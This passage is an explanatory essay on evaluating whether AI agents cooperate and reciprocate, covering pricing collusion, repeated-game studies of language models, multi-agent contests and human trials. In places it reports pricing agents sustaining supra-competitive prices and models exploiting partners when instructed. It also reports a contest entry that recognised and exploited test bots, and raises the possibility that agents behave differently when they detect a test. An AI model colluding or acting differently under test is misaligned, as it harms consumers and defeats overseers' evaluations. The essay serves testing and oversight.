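Finally, regulators or independent testers can inspect what the agents do. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand a company's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated version of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. Testing only for retaliation would miss sellers like the UCB pair, so testers should also compare prices with costs and with what competing sellers would charge. That comparison takes judgement, because high prices can also reflect high costs or strong demand.

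Reading a language model's reasoning doesn't replace such tests. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied nine models and found that the one whose reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

### What competition law covers

Existing law is easier to apply to agreements and shared software than to agents that learn separately to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that adopting pricing software independently would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, because authorities look for explicit communication between companies.

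Recent cases have focused on software suppliers. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, over what it called "an unlawful scheme to decrease competition among landlords". Calder-Wang and Kim report that the case settled in November 2025. Brazil's competition authority has settled a case involving Aprix, which makes pricing software for petrol stations, but Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026) describes the wider legal debate there as far from resolved. Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis* (2026) cites new legislation in California (AB 325) and New York (S. 7882).

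## Testing whether an agent reciprocates

A high cooperation rate can mislead a designer, because very different rules can produce it. The table shows what four rules earn over 100 rounds at the junction, where the payoffs are 37, 30, 17 and 0. The alternating partner defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones.

| Agent's rule | Agent with a copy of itself | Agent with a constant defector | Constant defector earns | Alternating partner earns |
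|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 0 | 3,700 | 3,350 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3,000 | 1,683 | 1,720 | 1,850 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3,000 | 1,666 | 1,740 | 3,350 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3,000 | 850 | 2,700 | 2,100 |

All four agents cooperate in every round with copies of themselves, and they differ only when a partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns 3,000 points from any of them. A partner that always defects earns 700 points more than that against the unconditional cooperator and 1,280 fewer against tit-for-tat. The alternating partner earns 350 points more against tit-for-two-tats than a steady cooperator would, though tit-for-two-tats looks almost as safe as tit-for-tat against the other partners.

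A low cooperation rate also doesn't show whether an agent reciprocates. Tit-for-tat cooperates with the constant defector in only one round out of 100, as a reciprocator should.

### What to measure

A test should first measure how often the agent cooperates after its partner cooperates and how often it cooperates after its partner defects. The comparison has to hold the agent's own previous move fixed, because some rules respond to that too. If the agent has just cooperated, tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation and win-stay-lose-shift all copy the partner's last move. If the agent has just defected, tit-for-tat still copies the partner, permanent retaliation defects regardless, and win-stay-lose-shift does the opposite of what the partner did.

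Some of these situations may never come up in ordinary play. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by describing each possible outcome of the previous round to a model and asking for its next move, 50 times per outcome. They used Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and called the moves L and R. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated.

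| Model | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

The fifth model, GPT-5, fell between Claude's pattern and win-stay-lose-shift. It cooperated 54% of the time after it alone had defected.

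All the models in the table responded strongly to a partner's defection when they had cooperated themselves. Only Llama 3.3 also rewarded a partner's cooperation after its own defection, cooperating 98% of the time if the partner had cooperated and 56% if it had not. In that situation, Gemini cooperated more often if the partner had defected, and the other two ignored the partner's move.

The answers also depend on how much history the agent sees. When Pal and colleagues described the previous two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 defected even after mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before that.

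The next measure is exploitability, which is how much a partner can gain by defecting instead of always cooperating. Testing the agent against a few fixed defectors gives only a lower limit on that gain, as the tit-for-two-tats example shows. If the agent remembers only the previous round, the designer can calculate the partner's best plan exactly. Pal and colleagues checked whether any opponent could earn more against a model's rule than the rule earns against itself. All five models passed in an endless game, but only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 passed when the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round.

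Claude Sonnet 4 failed narrowly. Against a constant defector, its rule alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn. The average is 3, the same as for mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first. With a continuation probability of 0.99, the defector therefore expects about 301 points, compared with 300 for cooperating. With the junction payoffs, the defector would average 27 points a round, compared with 30 for cooperating.

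For more complicated policies, the designer can freeze the agent and train an attacker to earn as much as possible from it, as Piche and colleagues did with their language models. If the attacker fails, a better one might still succeed. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for testing learning agents, includes a behavioural audit that varies how cooperative the partner is and when it deviates.

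A partner that knows which round is last can slightly exploit even a good reciprocator. Against tit-for-tat, defecting only in round 100 earns 3,007 points. The designer should therefore check how large the gain is as well as whether there is one.

To test how the agent recovers from an error, the designer can flip a single move. If one of two tit-for-tat players accidentally defects in round 10, they finish 100 rounds with 1,972 and 1,935 points instead of 3,000 each, a loss that a test without errors would miss. The designer should flip some of the agent's own moves as well as its partner's, because an agent that forgives others may still retaliate when a partner punishes it for its own mistake.

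*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested forgiveness in ten-round games with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. One partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection. Changing the names of the choices, their order and the units of payment left mutual cooperation at 10% or below in all but two variations. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

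This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was unforgiving. Its partner cooperated in the last nine rounds whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting in all of them earned 90 points and cooperating would have earned 72. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance how this partner would behave, it defected in every round. A better test partner would defect once by accident and reciprocate from then on, so that a selfish agent would also have a reason to forgive.

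Varying the chance that the game ends after each round shows whether the agent's cooperation depends on future gains. Pal and colleagues tested the models with four such chances, from 1% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't adjust. As the chance of ending rose, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after mutual defection and after it had exploited its partner. In games that the models knew would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 always defected in the last round, while the other four cooperated throughout.

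Whether an agent should adjust to the continuation probability depends on what the designer wants. A car that still takes turns on the commuter's last day before moving away is a better partner than one that doesn't. But an agent that ignores the continuation probability may take poor risks with strangers. With Axelrod's payoffs, if half of all strangers reciprocate, cooperating is worthwhile only when the continuation probability is at least 0.6, so it isn't worthwhile when the interaction has a 50% chance of ending after each round.

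Finally, the designer should record separately what the agent, its partner and any outsiders gain or lose. A total can hide exploitation, because at the junction exploitation produces more points overall than mutual defection. The designer should also report results with steady cooperators separately, because an extorting car can otherwise look like a strict reciprocator.

### Choosing the partners

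All these measurements depend on the agent's partner. Copies of the agent are easy to obtain and show whether a pair can establish and maintain cooperation, but they share the agent's habits. Fixed strategies make it easier to see why a result occurred. Other learners show whether the agent encourages cooperation or teaches its partner to defect. Unfamiliar agents and people most resemble the partners the agent will meet in use.

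Crandall and colleagues combined several kinds of partner in the tournament that led them to build S# on S++. They compared 25 algorithms, including generous tit-for-tat and several learners, on a benchmark of 144 types of game with two players and two choices. Matches lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. The researchers ranked the algorithms on six measures:

- average score across all games and partners;
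- the share of partners with which the algorithm scored higher than any other;
- its worst relative score;
- how common it became in a simulated population where successful algorithms spread for 10,000 generations;
- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament, which count as separate measures.

The table shows some of the rankings, where 1 is best and algorithms can tie.

| Algorithm | Average score, 100 rounds | Average score, 1,000 rounds | Average score, 50,000 rounds | Worst relative score, 50,000 rounds |
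|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 11 | 14 | 22 | 23 |

Q-learning did much better than generous tit-for-tat in the longest games but worse in matches short enough for people, so a designer who ran only the longest games would miss this weakness. Generous tit-for-tat works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't adapt to its partner, which hurts it in other games and in long matches.

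The tournament measured success, not reciprocity. Bully holds out for the outcome it prefers and leaves its partner to adapt, yet it had the third-best average rank of the 25 programs. S++ ranked first or second on every measure but cooperated inconsistently with people, so success with other programs is a poor substitute for trials with people.

The Melting Pot contest of 2023 tested agents with partners that their designers had never seen. It attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funded it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted agents for four games, including Cleanup and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which eight players move around a map. The teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, but the final used 51 hidden ones with unfamiliar bots.

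In some scenarios, the submitted agents were in the majority and had to keep cooperation going when strangers joined them. In others, they were in the minority and had to fit in with the bots. The organisers designed the bots to behave in particular ways. One type cleaned the river only when other players did.

Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best algorithm the organisers used for comparison. The winning team wrote separate rules for each game, including a way to distinguish its own agents from the test bots, and used no learning.

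This approach succeeded because of the scoring. Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams only by the average reward of the submitted agents. Agents from high-scoring teams often left the test bots with poor rewards. In one game, two submitted agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory.

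In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results. They labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it required, then estimated each entry's abilities with a statistical model. The top entries were more likely than others to score well in scenarios that required no cooperative ability, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. In the organisers' analysis of eight entries, the winner was the weakest in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

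Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should rank teams separately in each game, use more varied scenarios, and measure how well the test bots do. The last measure matters most for reciprocity because it shows how the agents treat strangers.

A successor contest in 2024 tested agents built on language models in five settings, including haggling and a labour dispute. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams submitted only the code around the model, so nobody could win by paying for a more powerful one. Some agents negotiated moderately well, but they struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. An agent that reciprocates in a group needs to enforce norms. Language models have improved considerably since the contest, so newer agents may do better.

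### Working out the rule from recorded play

Designers often have only a record of past games and can't ask what a player would have done in other situations. Strategy frequency estimation, a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced, uses such records to estimate how many players follow each rule. The researcher lists candidate rules and assumes that each player follows one of them but makes the wrong move with probability γ in any round. If a rule correctly predicts m of a player's n moves, the probability of that record under the rule is

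(1 − γ)^m × γ^(n − m).

The method then finds the value of γ and the share of players following each rule that make the whole set of records most likely.

Suppose γ is 0.1 and a commuter meets the car four times. The car pushes in at the second meeting and waits at the other three. The commuter pushes in at the third meeting and waits at the others.

| Rule | Predicted moves | Probability of the commuter's record |
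|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Wait, wait, push, wait | 0.656 |
| Always cooperate | Wait, wait, wait, wait | 0.073 |
| Permanent retaliation | Wait, wait, push, push | 0.073 |
| Always defect | Push, push, push, push | 0.001 |

This record is nine times as likely under tit-for-tat as under unconditional cooperation or permanent retaliation. But if both drivers had waited every time, the record would have the same probability, 0.656, under all three rules, and the method couldn't distinguish them.

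The estimates can therefore change even if the player doesn't. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that tit-for-tat accounted for 90% of GPT-5.2's play without chat but 47% with one chat before each game. They attribute the difference to its human partners' behavior, because those who could chat defected much less often.

Designers can make the records more informative by having a computer flip occasional moves or by using a partner that defects at planned points. They also need a list of rules that includes the ones players actually use, because the method will assign a player whose true rule is missing to whichever listed rule fits best. Kasberger and colleagues, for example, could identify win-shift-lose-shift only because they had included it in their list.

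### Trials with people

People's behaviour also depends on what they believe about the machine, including who benefits from its earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues tested this with 1,198 participants in the United States, using two games. In the simpler game, the participant chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner. In the other, the partner first decided whether to let the participant make that choice. This decision could be kind or unkind to the participant, depending on what would have happened otherwise.

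One group had a human partner. The other five had a machine that imitated human choices, and these groups received different information about the machine's earnings. The table shows how often participants chose the more generous division across both games.

| Who received the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| The human partner | 29.9% |
| Another participant, through a machine | 24.3% |
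| The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |
| Participants were not told | 14.5% |

The researchers also estimated how much extra weight people gave to their partner's payoff after a kind act. The weight was 0.13 for a human partner and not significantly different for a machine whose earnings went to a human. It was about zero in the other three groups.

This casts doubt on much of the earlier evidence. In 132 of 160 previous experiments, researchers told participants nothing about the machine's earnings. Participants who aren't told may believe whatever suits them. In the uninformed group, 42% thought nobody would get the money, compared with 18% of people who read the same instructions but had no decisions to make.

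However, participants made 30 separate choices without feedback, so the experiment measured willingness to return a single favour, not cooperation over time. In addition, the programmer's share went into the researchers' budget, which some people may have been less willing to support than an individual.

A trial should therefore tell participants who benefits from the agent's success, and the beneficiary should be the same as in real use. A self-driving car saves its passenger time, so in a trial of the car's policy a real person should receive the car's points. Participants should also know that their partner is a machine if customers will know.

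Stakes are usually low in these experiments. In the study by Anwar and Georgalos, each point was worth 8 pence, and one of the seven games counted for payment. Defecting against a cooperator immediately gained a player 7 points, worth 56 pence if that game was chosen, or 8 pence on average. A driver who is late for work has much more to gain. One solution is to repeat part of the trial with a smaller group and far higher payments.

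Most experiments are also too short to show whether people's behaviour changes as they get used to an agent or hear how others have exploited it. The games with GPT-5.2 lasted five rounds on average and the sessions took less than 40 minutes, whereas a commuter might keep meeting the same car for months.

The sample has to be large enough and resemble the people who will meet the agent. If disclosure lowers cooperation from 45% to 35% and each person makes one decision, a trial needs about 370 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Repeated decisions provide more information, but 50 rounds from one pair don't count as 50 independent observations. Students and online workers may behave differently from the wider public. Results also differed between Japan and the United States, so a trial in one country can't establish how people in another will behave.

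### Problems that remain

Researchers still lack a definition of cooperation that works for every task. Crandall and colleagues used the Nash bargaining solution, Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative behaviour by the total reward to everyone, and Smith and colleagues decided in advance which strategies counted as cooperative. These definitions can conflict. Suppose one plan gives an agent 60 points and its partner 10, another gives them 30 each, and they get nothing without a deal. The first plan has the higher total (70 against 60), but the second has the higher product (900 against 600), which makes it the Nash bargaining solution if these are the only two plans. An agent that insists on the first plan would count as cooperative if judged by total reward, but as a bully if judged by the Nash bargaining solution.

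The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded a University of Michigan project to standardise such measurements, with an emphasis on outcomes. Until researchers agree on a standard, designers can report results under several definitions and show where the results differ.

When a test partner adapts, the result applies only to that partner at that stage of its training. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no agent can learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner, so testing with a finite set of partners can't guarantee success in general. If the agent keeps learning after the test, the results soon apply to a policy it no longer follows. The designer can freeze the policy before release or repeat the tests regularly.

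An agent might also behave differently if it recognises a test. The Melting Pot winner needed no general intelligence to identify the test bots, because its designers had written rules for doing so. Language models are trained on a lot of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model could still recognise Axelrod's payoffs even though Pal and colleagues replaced the usual names of the moves. Akata and colleagues also tried different cover stories, and GPT-4 remained just as reluctant to forgive. Disguised tests are useful, especially if they look like the agent's ordinary work, but they can't rule out recognition.

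Even an honest result in a game may not carry over to real use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that researchers designed most negotiation simulations to study mixed motives, not to test products, and that agents' behaviour depends heavily on context. Pal and colleagues' experiments support this. When they added a sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro began defecting almost all the time. When the sentence told the models to exploit the other agent, all five models tested did so.

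A test result therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested. The models in both studies also have successors, which may behave differently. The designer should test the complete product and repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

After simulations and trials with people, the manufacturer would test the self-driving car on a closed track, then run a few cars at real junctions. It could record who waited, for how long, and how much the cars delayed other traffic. It should also compare these junctions with similar ones that the cars don't use. If commuters start pushing in more often only where the cars drive, they are probably learning to exploit the cars, whatever the earlier tests found.
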